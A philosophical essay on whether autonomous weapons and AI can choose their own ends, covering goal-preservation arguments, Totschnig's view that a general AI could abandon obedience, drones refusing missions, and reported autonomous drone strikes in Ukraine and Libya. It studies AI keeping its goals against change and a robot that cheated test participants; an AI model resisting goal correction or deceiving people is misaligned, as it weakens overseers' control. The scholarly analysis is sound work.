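Training is clearly like brainwashing in one respect, because it changes a network's parameters directly and the network normally has no chance to refuse. A good teacher offers reasons that a pupil can reject. Engineers can also restore an earlier copy of the network and retrain it until it behaves as they want, while parents can raise a child only once and have little control over what the child learns from other children.

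But early upbringing doesn't work mainly through reasons either. Parents stop a two-year-old from biting by scolding and praising, long before the child can judge their methods. If he grows into a gentle adult, the gentleness seems to become his own rather than his parents' because he can question it, compare it with other things he values and, at least in principle, give it up.

Mele later described a case that makes it harder to argue that being designed is enough to make someone unfree. A goddess assembles a human embryo so that, thirty years later, the man who grows from it will judge a certain act to be best and perform it. He grows up normally and reasons as well as anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether he acts freely. If he doesn't, but a neighbour with the same kind of life does, the difference must lie in the goddess's plan, and it is hard to see how her plan gives him less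 control over his life.

These cases suggest that what matters most is whether a machine can later assess and revise the ends it started with. In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) treats design as a form of covert manipulation but concedes that a "weak" enough design, which set only abstract, high-level aims, might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. By this measure, an order to protect a convoy would be a strong design, while an instruction to find out what is worth doing and do it would be much weaker. The threshold is unclear, and Courtenage is not certain that anyone could define it.

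### Are the machine's decisions really its designers'?

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* reaches a similar conclusion without examining how values arise. Robillard argues that a weapon is a social institution in physical form unless it is a genuine agent. In *The ‘Killer Robots’ Are Us* (2018), an essay for The New York Times, he asks readers to imagine a group of people carrying out every step of a killer robot's program by hand. They would make the same choices as the robot, and we would think of them as an organisation following a plan. He concludes that such robots express the intentions of the people who design and use them. His view is close to Israel's position that only people decide.

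The example shows that it makes no moral difference whether silicon or people carry out the procedure, but it doesn't show whose decision the result is. In principle, a very large team of clerks could also work through every step of a person's brain activity. The resulting decisions would still be the person's, and not those of the clerks or whoever scanned the brain.

The comparison with institutions is also imperfect. When a parliament founds a central bank, somebody at the bank decides next year's interest rates, not the parliament. Hakli and Mäkelä point out that human groups always remain under their members' control, while robots at some point begin to act without continuous human control. Robillard accepts that a weapon may do something that none of its makers intended, but he attributes this to the blind spots of any large group.

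Robillard restated the argument in *Does Terminator Have Rights?* (2025), where he describes AI as the programmers' collective intentions made physical. This is convincing for the radar-hunting drone, since people set all its goals, but it does not settle whether that would be true of every possible machine. In 2017 he had conceded that a machine's learning algorithms might make its decisions truly its own, and said he would then count it as an agent. His argument is mainly about who would be responsible in each case.

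### Why a machine might protect its goal

Even a machine that was able to change its final goal might have no reason to do so. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both argued that a rational agent would normally protect the goal it has. Suppose the drone scores each mission by U, the number of lorries that arrive. It expects 18 to arrive if it keeps this goal, but only 12 if it adopts the goal of saving fuel instead. It has to compare the two options by its present goal, so it keeps that goal if

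E[U | keep] > E[U | change]

where E is the expected value. Since 18 is more than 12, the drone keeps its goal. The goal of saving fuel would favour the change, but the drone doesn't have that goal when it decides.

The argument holds only if the agent has a stable final goal about what happens after the change and can roughly predict the change's effects. The change must also be an option the agent considers, rather than something engineers do to it by retraining.

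Omohundro and Bostrom both allowed for exceptions. Suppose the enemy offers to let all 20 lorries through if the drone permanently replaces its goal. If the drone believes the offer, it will accept, since 20 is more than 18. It will then have changed its final goal, but only to serve the goal the army gave it, so this is not yet self-government.

Dennis objects that no machine can predict perfectly, so it might change its goal by mistake, for instance by installing an update that it expected only to sharpen its vision. That would not be a choice of ends, just as a head injury that alters someone's character is not a choice. Dennis's stronger objection is that machines with limited time may settle for an option that is good enough, avoid risks or let a rule override the score, and such a machine might change its goal deliberately. The argument for protecting goals would not apply to that machine,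 though it would still need some reason to prefer the new goal.

A more recent reply, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) by Southan, Ward and Semler, denies that instrumental rationality, or taking suitable means to one's ends, requires an agent to preserve its goals. The drone should take the means to protecting the convoy while it has that goal, but once it drops the goal, it no longer has an end that calls for those means, so it never has the end while failing to take a required means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* likewise says that someone who has not adopted the necessary means to an end can become coherent again by dropping the end.

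Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that instrumental rationality does favour preserving one's desires, even if those desires are chosen at random. The two results can both be true, because rationality might favour keeping a goal without forbidding an agent to drop it. On this view, a drone that gave up the convoy would break no rule of instrumental rationality, even though instrumental rationality would favour keeping the goal.

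### Could understanding change a machine's goal?

Totschnig thinks a machine with a general understanding of the world could find a reason to change its final goal. He rejects the assumption that what an agent ultimately wants is separate from what it believes.

One of Totschnig's arguments is that a machine has to interpret its goal. Bostrom's imagined superintelligence, which turns the universe into paper clips, would have to decide whether something still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left and nobody to use it. Similarly, the drone might have to decide whether the lorries are still a convoy after their drivers have fled. Its answer could change as it learned more, and Totschnig says that for all practical purposes this would amount to full autonomy. That claim is too strong. Like a judge working out how an old law applies to new circumstances, the machine would have some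 freedom but would not be choosing the purpose it serves.

Totschnig's main argument is that a general intelligence would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some higher value supports it, and it would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the individual will, but he expects a general AI to change its original goal whichever view is correct. If he is right, people need not fear a superintelligence that single-mindedly makes paper clips, but they also can't count on keeping a superintelligence obedient.

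This argument works only if the machine cares whether its goal is justified, and doesn't just know that it isn't. An anthropologist may understand exactly why a community forbids a certain food and still eat it. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, and Totschnig's argument seems to assume that this is false. Even if values come from the individual will, a machine might still will what its makers built it to pursue.

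Bostrom's view also depends on the assumption that learning about the world leaves a machine's final goal unchanged. That is plausible if engineers store the goal separately and lock it. It is less obvious for a trained network, in which the same numbers may affect both what the network takes to be true and what it tends to pursue. Totschnig set aside the machines of 2020 because each understood only a narrow domain, such as road traffic. That reason does not apply to large language models, which have a much broader range.

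Totschnig accuses his opponents of imagining future AI as if it were one of today's programs. Segerdahl (2022) worries that the debate merely replaces this picture with one of human intelligence, and asks whether it is sensible to look for the right picture. This is a fair challenge to the main argument, because a machine that decides a goal is pointless might not lose interest in it, as people often do.

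A machine is most likely to choose its ends as people do if it has several values and can revise each in light of the others, with no value fixed as the standard for the rest. Suppose the drone values supplying the garrison, obeying the law and sparing civilians. It discovers that the lorries carry shells for bombarding a town, and concludes that it should stop helping such convoys. Later experience might lead it to give civilian lives more or less weight.

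Bellaby objects to a similar proposal, arguing that people bring values to such reflection because they are human, whereas programmers have to give a machine all of its values. But the mercenary who became a peace activist presumably also relied on a sympathy for his victims that he hadn't chosen. If he still chose his new ends in some sense, the drone may have too, even though people supplied its first values. The drone might still fall short of choosing its own ends because it feels nothing or cannot really revise the values its engineers installed.

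### A weapon that can refuse its mission

Bellaby argues that a weapon with real autonomy would be of no use to an army, because it could choose its own ends and decide to defy its owners. If its makers taught it that all lives count equally, it might conclude that killing its own side would do the least harm overall. It might also decide that hunger or climate change mattered more than the war.

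Soldiers seem to be a counterexample. Bellaby himself notes that they can always refuse an order and that armies expect them to refuse unjustified ones. Armies still find them useful, because soldiers rarely reject a whole war. Someone who can refuse may still nearly always obey, so Bellaby must also claim that a self-governing machine would refuse often or unpredictably.

A machine can also refuse an order without having ends of its own. Dennis describes an "ethical governor" that can use stored versions of the laws of war and the rules of engagement to veto an autonomous weapon's choice of target. If the governor stops a drone from bombing an ambulance, the drone is still carrying out instructions. An army could want this kind of refusal, just as it could want a drone to turn back when it loses its target.

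Machines might also be riskier than soldiers because armies can copy them. Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a 1 per cent chance of rejecting its mission. If they decide independently, about 10 will refuse, and even 50 refusals would be extremely unlikely. But if they have identical values and receive the same evidence, they may all reach the same conclusion. There is then a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 refuse at once. The average number of refusals is 10 in both cases, but a commander could plan for the loss of 10 drones much more easily than for a small chance of losing the whole force.

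A self-governing weapon may be possible even if it would be useless to an army, but that uselessness gives armies a strong reason to build weapons that cannot revise their final goals. If they did so, Hakli and Mäkelä's doubtful claim that robots cannot shed the attitudes their makers gave them would be true of weapons by design, even if it were false of other machines. A weapon that came to choose its own ends would probably do so because its designers had failed to prevent it.

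## Must a machine be able to feel in order to have ends of its own?

A drone could revise its values in the light of one another and give up its convoy without feeling anything. Many philosophers would then deny that its new ends were really its own, because they think that having an end requires sentience, the capacity for felt experience such as pain or pleasure. People who discuss this often run together three claims:

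- Autonomy needs sentience: a thing that feels nothing cannot have ends of its own.
- Moral responsibility needs sentience: a thing that feels nothing cannot deserve blame or punishment.
- Being wronged needs sentience: nobody can wrong a thing that feels nothing.

An argument for one of these claims may not support the others. A newborn baby is responsible for nothing, but anyone who hurts it for fun wrongs it. And even if nobody could wrong a drone by switching it off, the drone might still have had ends of its own before it was switched off.

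### Punishing the aircraft

Sparrow argues that a machine must be able to suffer to be responsible for a war crime. Holding the aircraft that bombed the surrendering soldiers responsible means treating it as something that can properly be blamed, and therefore punished, so we must at least be able to imagine punishing it. He considers docking a robot's wages, restricting its movements, giving it electric shocks through its damage sensors and destroying it. But he assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer, and he finds it hard to imagine any of these making a machine suffer.

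Not every setback would count as suffering. A bereaved relative who asked whether the aircraft had suffered enough would not be satisfied to hear that its gears were dry, or that it had been unable to play chess online. Sparrow's test imagines that the aircraft is punished and then found innocent, because another one dropped the bomb. Its suffering counts only if people would then feel they had seriously wronged it and owed it something. So on his view, people could rightly punish a machine only if they could also wrong it.

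This argument doesn't directly concern how a machine gets its ends. Sparrow grants that an intelligent robot would probably have states that function like desires, and a structure that moves it to pursue them. A conclusion about autonomy follows only if we add his principle that autonomy and responsibility go hand in hand:

1. A fully autonomous agent is responsible for what it does.
2. Only an agent that can suffer is responsible for what it does.
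3. So a fully autonomous agent can suffer.

The argument is valid, and Sparrow seems to accept something like it. He denies that even very intelligent machines would be full moral agents, on the grounds that it is hard to see how anyone could hold them responsible. But this is an odd test of whether a machine is autonomous. The aircraft would fail it because of what people could or couldn't do to it after the bombing, however it had arrived at its ends. If an unfeeling machine chose its ends by reasoning from its own experience, it might be better to give up the first premise and say that the machine was autonomous but not responsible.

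### Guilt that doesn't hurt

Zac Cogley, whose essay in The Gradient defends holding military robots responsible, denies that responsibility requires suffering. He supposes that engineers could give a robot "machine guilt", a state that represents an action as wrong, registers how serious the wrong was and makes the robot revise its assessment of similar actions. Criticism would trigger this state, as it often triggers guilt in people, but the state would not be unpleasant.

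In Cogley's version of the bombing, the aircraft may have attacked because friendly troops had recently suffered serious losses after accepting a false surrender. Suppose an officer tells the aircraft that this was no excuse, and it then lowers the value it gives to attacking people waving white flags and reports the change. Cogley thinks the aircraft would deserve blame, because blame would serve its usual purpose of marking an action as wrong and getting the wrongdoer to acknowledge it.

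He concedes that punishment in the strict sense must harm the offender. But people could destroy or disable the robot in a way that expressed condemnation, and this might deter others, restore trust or teach other robots what not to do. If the only thing missing is the satisfaction of hurting the culprit, he thinks people should do without it. He also expects such robots to be incapable of pain and to have few projects of their own, so armies could send them to war without wronging them. If so, a machine could be blameworthy even though nobody could wrong it.

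The benefits Cogley lists are reasons to do something to the robot, but they don't show that the robot deserves it. An e-mail filter also changes when a user marks a message as misfiled, and nobody thinks the filter is to blame. Cogley's robot is supposed to differ because it represents its action as *wrong*, so a lot depends on whether it does that or just stores a number that engineers have labelled "wrong". He also allows that engineers could make the robot correct itself as soon as people pointed out a mistake, in which case there would be little point in punishing it.

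People's readiness to blame robots doesn't settle whether a machine must feel in order to have ends of its own, either. Cogley describes an experiment with a robot, Robovie, which the experimenters secretly controlled. Participants had to find seven items to win a game. All of them found more, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Afterwards 65 per cent held the robot accountable to some degree, while nobody held a vending machine accountable. This is evidence of how people react to a talking robot that cheats them, and most participants wrongly believed that it was operating by itself.

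Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some AI systems can be responsible in the "attributability" sense, which has less to do with punishment. Roughly, a bad action counts against an agent in this sense because it expresses something about that agent, whether or not it would be right to make the agent suffer for it. If they are right, Sparrow's argument applies only to the kind of responsibility that could justify punishment.

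### Can anything matter to a thing that feels nothing?

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues more directly that ends require feeling. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. It behaves exactly as the person would, so it may complain about cold weather without feeling cold. Véliz regards algorithms as a limited kind of zombie because they do some things people do, such as choosing whom to hire, but feel nothing.

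Véliz considers eight meanings of "autonomy" and rejects most of them as poor tests of moral agency. Acting without human help, for example, is a poor test because a tornado does it too. She keeps self-governance and responsiveness to reasons, and argues that algorithms have neither. If a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, the person's aching arms are, in her view, an instruction to the robot rather than a reason, because it doesn't want to relieve them and doesn't know what aching feels like. Feeling also helps people change their ends. A woman with a religious upbringing may change the course of her life because she feels dissatisfied with it, but Véliz thinks a killer robot could not become a pacifist.

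Véliz holds that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt pain. That might prevent an unfeeling machine from being a moral agent, but the machine could still have ends unrelated to anyone's pain, such as mapping the sea floor.

The other part is about motivation and would apply to every end. Following the philosopher David Hume, Véliz thinks that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act morally, and that an agent not moved by any feeling arguably cannot have goals of its own. She writes that "entities that do not feel cannot value".

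Véliz states flatly that algorithms do not govern themselves, but says only that it is unclear whether a zombie could have motives of its own. Some of her evidence about algorithms is out of date. In 2021 she wrote that nobody could persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, but language models now often change their answers when users give them arguments. If these models still don't respond to reasons as people do, the difference must be something other than whether arguments can change their answers.

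In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) distinguishes two senses of having an end. In the functional sense, an agent has an end if it is disposed to bring something about. Engineers could give a robot some of its ends and an algorithm for choosing others based on its experiences. He compares this to parents teaching a child some ends and leaving others to genes and experience. In the affective sense, the agent must also have an emotional stake in the outcome.

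Suppose a robot on an uninhabited island has chosen, by such an algorithm, to arrange the stones on the beach by size. It can explain what is good about this, and it would stop if the work got in anyone's way. Then a storm scatters the stones. If the robot cannot feel frustration, MacIntosh would say that nobody needs to accommodate its end, because nobody, "not even the machine", cares whether it succeeds. If a child had arranged the stones, other people would have some reason not to kick them over.

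This argument is mainly about whether people can wrong a machine. At most, it shows that an end in which a machine has no stake gives people no obligations to the machine. Arranging the stones was still the robot's end in the functional sense. MacIntosh doubts that an unfeeling machine could be a full moral agent, but he suggests it might be fit to rule people, since it could work out which rules would best serve their ends. It should not vote with them, though, because a vote is meant to express the voter's own interests.

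Véliz and MacIntosh both rely on the premise that nothing can matter to a thing that feels nothing. Used to show that ends require feeling, the argument would run as follows:

1. An end is an agent's own only if it matters to the agent whether the end is achieved.
2. Nothing can matter to a thing that feels nothing.
3. So a thing that feels nothing has no ends of its own.

The argument needs a single meaning of "matter" that makes both premises true, but the word has more than one. If an outcome matters to a drone when the drone spends fuel on it, gives up other plans for it and tries again after failing, the second premise is false, because a machine can do all this without feeling. If an outcome matters to an agent only when it is good or bad from the agent's own point of view, the second premise is plausible, but it is unclear whether an end has to matter in this way to be the agent's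 own.

Human cases don't settle whether having ends of one's own requires feeling. A woman with severe depression may feel nothing for weeks and still get up every morning to feed her children. Their welfare is her own end throughout. But she has cared about them with feeling in the past and probably will again, and someone who thinks feeling is required can say that this is why the end is hers.

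### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that deploying autonomous weapons would be wrong even if the weapons' moral decisions were as good as people's, because a machine cannot act for the right reasons. They compare such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules of war but is unmoved by moral considerations. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to fight even if he never killed the wrong person. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that this objection applies to a mine that can choose whom to kill but not to an ordinary mine, although the mine that can choose might be better overall because it could spare civilians.

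According to the summary in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), they also doubt that anyone could reduce human moral judgement to an exhaustive list of principles, which a programmer would need to write it into a robot. This objection has little to do with feeling. It is also less convincing now that networks learn from examples to make distinctions for which nobody wrote a rule, as Cogley points out. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, raises a broader doubt, that the project of building ethics into machines misunderstands what ethics is.

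The argument about right reasons depends partly on whether machines can have beliefs and desires. On a common view, to act for a reason is to act because of a belief and a desire. A drone would break off an attack for a reason if it believed there were wounded people in the vehicle and wanted to spare them. Others replace the desire with a different attitude, in which the drone takes the presence of the wounded to count in favour of breaking off. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser deny that machines could have any of these attitudes, whereas Sparrow had attributed them to machines, but in quotation marks. If functional beliefs and values are enough for acting for a reason, this part of the argument fails, because trained machines can have them.

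The rest of the argument depends on experience. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, reports that the three philosophers think moral judgement plausibly requires a felt quality, but don't claim that consciousness is necessary for it. In a 2017 paper with Brian Talbot, Jenkins and Purves went further and argued that robots cannot act for reasons because they are not conscious. If so, a drone that detected the wounded, gave their safety great weight and turned away would still not be acting for a reason, whereas a decent soldier who did the same would be. Semler objects that these philosophers don't explain why a lack of consciousness would make this difference.

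Other replies challenge the conclusion about deployment. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, calls the argument unsound. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) points out that real soldiers do not always act for good reasons, and concludes that it may be better to send weapons that cannot act for bad ones. For example, a drone that feels nothing cannot kill out of hatred. This may be a good reason to use drones, but it does not show that a drone could have ends of its own.

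### Goals in learning systems

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to raise its reward score, and it can come to pursue a goal despite many obstacles. Semler notes that on some minimal accounts, goal-directed behaviour is enough for agency. On these accounts, even bacteria are agents, and so are simple reinforcement-learning systems, as the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2023.

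Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, argues that a system can have agency to different degrees in different respects. These are how goal-directed and autonomous it is, and how well it can affect its surroundings directly, plan for the long term and act for reasons. A chess program may plan far ahead but affect nothing beyond the game, while the basic radar-hunting drone can destroy a vehicle with hardly any planning. Feeling is not one of these respects, and a system could rank high in all of them without feeling anything, unless acting for reasons requires consciousness, as Talbot, Jenkins and Purves believe.

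Choosing one's own ends takes much more than minimal agency, so Semler examines more demanding capacities, including belief. Someone who packs a passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but this belief doesn't feel like anything. The most popular theories explain belief by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal role, none of which requires conscious experience.

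Desire is a harder case, because some philosophers define it in terms of pleasure. Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure is not part of the desire, since causes are distinct from their effects. Many desires also seem to involve no feeling. A teacher may want a marker so she can write on the whiteboard, and want to write there so she can share her knowledge, without either desire feeling like anything.

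But the teacher is conscious, and she might not want to share her knowledge if she had never enjoyed or suffered anything. Examples of people with unfelt desires can't rule this out. Semler recognises the same gap in the argument about moral understanding. Véliz allows that people can sympathise with kinds of pain they have never had, as long as they have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. The people in Semler's examples have at least that sense.

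In reply, Semler questions how much this basic experience contributes. Having been sad is not enough to understand depression, and people understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though they cannot imagine its suffering. If they reach this conclusion mainly by reasoning, a machine that knew what pain does to animals might reach it too. Semler concedes that this is partly speculative, since nothing yet has moral understanding without consciousness, but puts the burden of proof on those who say that consciousness is necessary.

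It is not obvious that a machine must be able to feel in order to have ends of its own. Every creature we know to care about anything can also feel, but this is only weak evidence that caring depends on feeling. These creatures are all animals with a common evolutionary history, and feeling may just be how evolution happened to make them pursue their goals.

### States and companies

States and companies also seem to have ends. A company can pursue a larger market share for decades, even after everyone who chose that goal has died, yet few people think the company itself feels anything. Semler cites the philosopher Christian List, among others, for the view that groups can be moral agents without being conscious.

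A group can even adopt an aim that none of its members wants. Suppose the three trustees of a medical charity are deciding whether to make ending malaria in a province its main aim. Their rules require them to adopt the aim if the need is great enough, the charity has the money, and the local government agrees. They vote on each condition separately.

| Trustee | Great enough need? | Enough money? | Government agrees? | Personally favours the aim? |
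|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Charity, by majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adopts it under the rules |

Each of the three trustees thinks a different condition fails, and so opposes the aim. But each condition passes by two votes to one, so the charity adopts the aim. The charity's aim is therefore not just a wish that its trustees share.

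But these groups are made up of people who feel. The trustees disagree about malaria, but they may all care about the sick, and the charity might never have had any aims without people who cared. Semler acknowledges that group agency might require consciousness in this way, and makes a case for unconscious agents that doesn't depend on groups.

We can test the reply by supposing that the charity replaces its staff, and then its trustees, with software, one post at a time. It continues to raise money and buy mosquito nets, and an auditor reading its accounts would notice no difference. The charity still has its aim in the functional sense. Whether the aim still matters to the charity depends on whether it is true that nothing can matter to a thing that feels nothing, so the comparison with groups can't refute that premise.

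Companies may also show that something can be responsible for what it does without being able to be wronged. A court can fine a company for polluting a river, and many people would say that the company itself was to blame. But if the state dissolved the company without good reason, it would wrong the owners, staff and customers rather than the company.

### What an unfeeling drone could choose

The different senses of choosing an end can be applied to the convoy drone, supposing that it feels nothing.

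| What the drone does | Is this possible without feeling? |
|---|---|
| Protects the lorries, and tries again after a failure | Yes |
| Decides to look for ambushes first, as a way of protecting them | Yes |
| Adopts a new final end by a procedure that depends on its own experience | Yes, in the functional sense |
| Gives up an end because it conflicts with its other values | Yes, if functional values are enough |
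| Cares whether it achieves its end | Only if caring does not require feeling |
| Has a stake in its end that other people should respect | Only if an unfeeling thing can have interests |

Sparrow's fifth condition doesn't mention feeling, so an unfeeling drone that gave up its convoy after reasoning from its own experience could arguably meet the condition. If the drone must also care about its new end, the answer depends on whether anything can matter to an unfeeling thing, which is disputed. That requirement would also make the condition much harder to apply to a weapon, because investigators have no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything.

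## Which existing weapons meet which definition?

Weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention have been in service for decades, but nobody has shown that any weapon has goals of its own. Recent drones are hard to classify because their users say little about how they work, so outsiders have to rely on wreckage, intelligence reports and advertising.

### A ship's gun and a radar hunter

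*Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (Müller, 2016) reports that current versions of the Phalanx can identify and attack missiles, aircraft and boats by themselves, using criteria that the operator sets. A commander switches the gun to "weapons free" only when it is nearly certain that any fast object resembling a missile is hostile. A comparable German system that protects tanks reacts in under 400 milliseconds, too fast for a person to approve each shot.

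In this mode, the Phalanx is an autonomous weapon under both the US directive and the UN's paragraph 25, because a person sets the criteria but the gun determines which object meets them. It would not have met Britain's old definition, because it does not understand why the ship needs defending.

Israel's Harpy closely resembles the radar-hunting drone in the earlier example. Just Security calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, which seems too cautious when a crew sends the Harpy to search an area for any enemy radar. If the crew had already located a particular radar and expected the Harpy to find only that one, the attack would be closer to firing a homing missile.

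### When the radio link fails

Many drones can finish an attack after losing contact with their operator. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that circles until it has something to strike, could follow a target without a data link. But a person picked the target and flew the drone almost to its final dive, so the weapon was semi-autonomous.

The drones of Operation Spiderweb probably belong in the same class. In June 2025 Ukraine used small quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones' software could correct the flight path after a loss of signal, identify and rank targets, and detonate the explosive on impact. If an operator picked a row of parked aircraft and the drone chose one of them, it was only choosing within a group that a person had selected. A drone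 that lost its signal and searched for aircraft elsewhere on the airfield would have been selecting targets itself, but Just Security doesn't report that this happened.

A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described how Libyan government forces used the Kargu-2, a drone made by the Turkish company STM, to find supply convoys and retreating fighters, and to attack them without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted as a fully autonomous weapon. STM rejects this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

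A missing data connection does not prove that a Kargu-2 selected its own target. The operator may have marked a lorry on the screen before the connection dropped, or the drone may have found the lorry by itself, and people on the ground would have seen the same thing either way. Without software or mission records from the drones used in Libya, the Kargu-2 is only an alleged example of an autonomous weapon in combat.

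### What investigators found in the V2U

There is better evidence for Russia's V2U, a small attack drone that Ukraine has repeatedly captured. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 that the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets with AI (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). But United24 Media reported that operators could also control it manually, using a Ukrainian mobile network's SIM card. A person might therefore have directed any particular attack by an early V2U.

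Russia then removed the link. In September 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, wrote that he had examined a third captured V2U without a modem (Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026) quotes the post). CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* dates the change slightly later. It reports that drones from June and July 2025 had modems, while those from October and November had no means of communication. The onboard computer, built around a module from the American company Nvidia, reportedly runs YOLOv5, a neural network trained to find objects in images.

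The V2U also navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground, but this is weak evidence that it selects targets. American Tomahawk missiles already matched images of terrain in the 1980s, as Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* points out, and people choose where a Tomahawk goes.

If a V2U has no modem, an operator cannot choose its target after launch, but could choose it beforehand and use the network only to guide the final dive. According to CSIS, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission in May 2025 after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. By CSIS's chronology, V2Us still had modems in June and July, so an operator might have redirected them. If the drones had been out of contact, the incident would be strong evidence that they selected the target themselves. CSIS also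 suggests that the drones coordinate by recognising marks painted on each other's wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, and Just Security writes that the V2U can "reportedly" carry out every step of an attack without an operator. Yet *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande's paper for CSIS, states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on board the drone. The paper's next sentence calls the V2U "fully autonomous".

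The two claims use different definitions. Bondar and Mande's end-to-end autonomy requires a system to work out how to achieve a goal it is given. It must plan its own route, navigate without satellites, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike. A drone that follows a stored route along a road and dives at a lorry doesn't meet that definition, but if nobody picked the lorry, it does select and attack a target in the Pentagon's sense. The V2U without a modem therefore probably meets the Pentagon's definition, even if Bondar and Mande are right that nobody has fielded a weapon that meets theirs.

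Such weapons still seem to be uncommon. Beskrestnov, who now advises Ukraine's defence ministry, said in June 2026 that both sides were in the early stages of combat-testing AI that chooses a target and decides to attack (tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*). In November, activists said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflicts but not yet in large numbers, according to Channel NewsAsia.

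### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The most detailed recent evidence concerns a different Russian drone, the Molniya. In the ordinary version, an operator locks on to a target, and the software keeps following the target's shape if the link to the operator fails. CSIS says the software does not classify what it is following, so this version is semi-autonomous.

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New York Times, which relied on Ukrainian officials and experts who had examined the wreckage of this and other Molniyas. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. It had a camera and an Nvidia computer but no antenna to link it to an operator. The computer was unencrypted, so the experts could read its code,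 which they said showed the kinds of target it had been trained to attack. They believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station and that it then chose its final target itself, perhaps the propane tanks.

The code is the important part of this evidence because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* observes, a drone without antennas could simply be flying a preset route. All the technical findings come from Ukraine, which is a party to the war, and Meduza notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Reporters saw two others and photographed the computers inside.

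Even if the findings are right, it is unclear whether the Molniya selected a target. If the operator's target was the station, the drone only chose where to hit it. If the station was just the place to start looking, the drone chose an object that matched a general description. McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, calls this partial autonomy, because people picked the area and software picked the point of impact. If the drone might have attacked a gas lorry parked across the road, it was selecting targets within a class, and the operator had only told it where to search.

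Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukrainian forces are also testing weapons in Crimea that select targets independently. *Украински AI* recounts that a Ukrainian manufacturer told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers after being instructed to destroy whatever they encountered.

McAuliffe doubts that the Bakhmut drones selected targets, because they were reportedly pre-programmed. But people also program a Harpy in advance. Whether the drones selected targets depends on whether their program contained positions to hit or a description of things to look for. If they would have attacked anything they met, they were applying hardly any criteria and were closer to flying mines than to the V2U.

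Russia's deputy defence minister, Yevkurov, said in August 2026 that the armed forces were paying special attention to AI modules that can find and strike targets by themselves, according to Sputnik's *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026). He had just mentioned drones that intercept other drones, so he may have meant modules for those drones.

### Should the definition follow capability or use?

Anduril's Altius can run a whole mission alone but reportedly attacks only with an operator's approval. It is an autonomous weapon if the definition is based on what a machine can do, and a semi-autonomous one if the definition is based on how people use it.

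The best reason to classify a weapon by its capability is that orders are easy to change. If only a written rule stops an Altius from attacking without approval, a commander whose radio links are failing could withdraw the rule in a minute. Russia removed the V2U's modem within months of first using the weapon. Reviewers can also test capability before a war, when nobody knows what orders crews will receive.

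On the other hand, a court judging an attack needs to know what people did in that attack. Telling the court only that the weapon was autonomous would be misleading if an officer had looked at the target and approved the strike. Capability is also hard to determine when it depends on software. The ordinary Molniya and the one that reached Zaporizhzhia are variants of the same aircraft, and an army might turn many camera drones into autonomous weapons by adding a small computer and a program. If that possibility were enough to make a weapon count as autonomous, the category would include almost every drone with a camera.

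It is sensible to count only what the weapon can do with the software it already has. The Altius would then be autonomous if its crew could let it attack on its own by changing a setting, but not if Anduril would first have to write and install a new program. It is unclear from public accounts which is true. Just Security attributes the need for approval to both the system's design and its operating procedure.

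We can also combine the two approaches, classifying the weapon by its capability and each attack by how the weapon is used. An Altius may then be an autonomous weapon that crews use for semi-autonomous attacks. Müller argues that autonomy comes in degrees and is always relative to something, which he thinks would make it very hard to write clear criteria for a ban. Classifying weapons and attacks separately removes some of that vagueness, but it would not help with the petrol station example.

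### What Anthropic refused to allow

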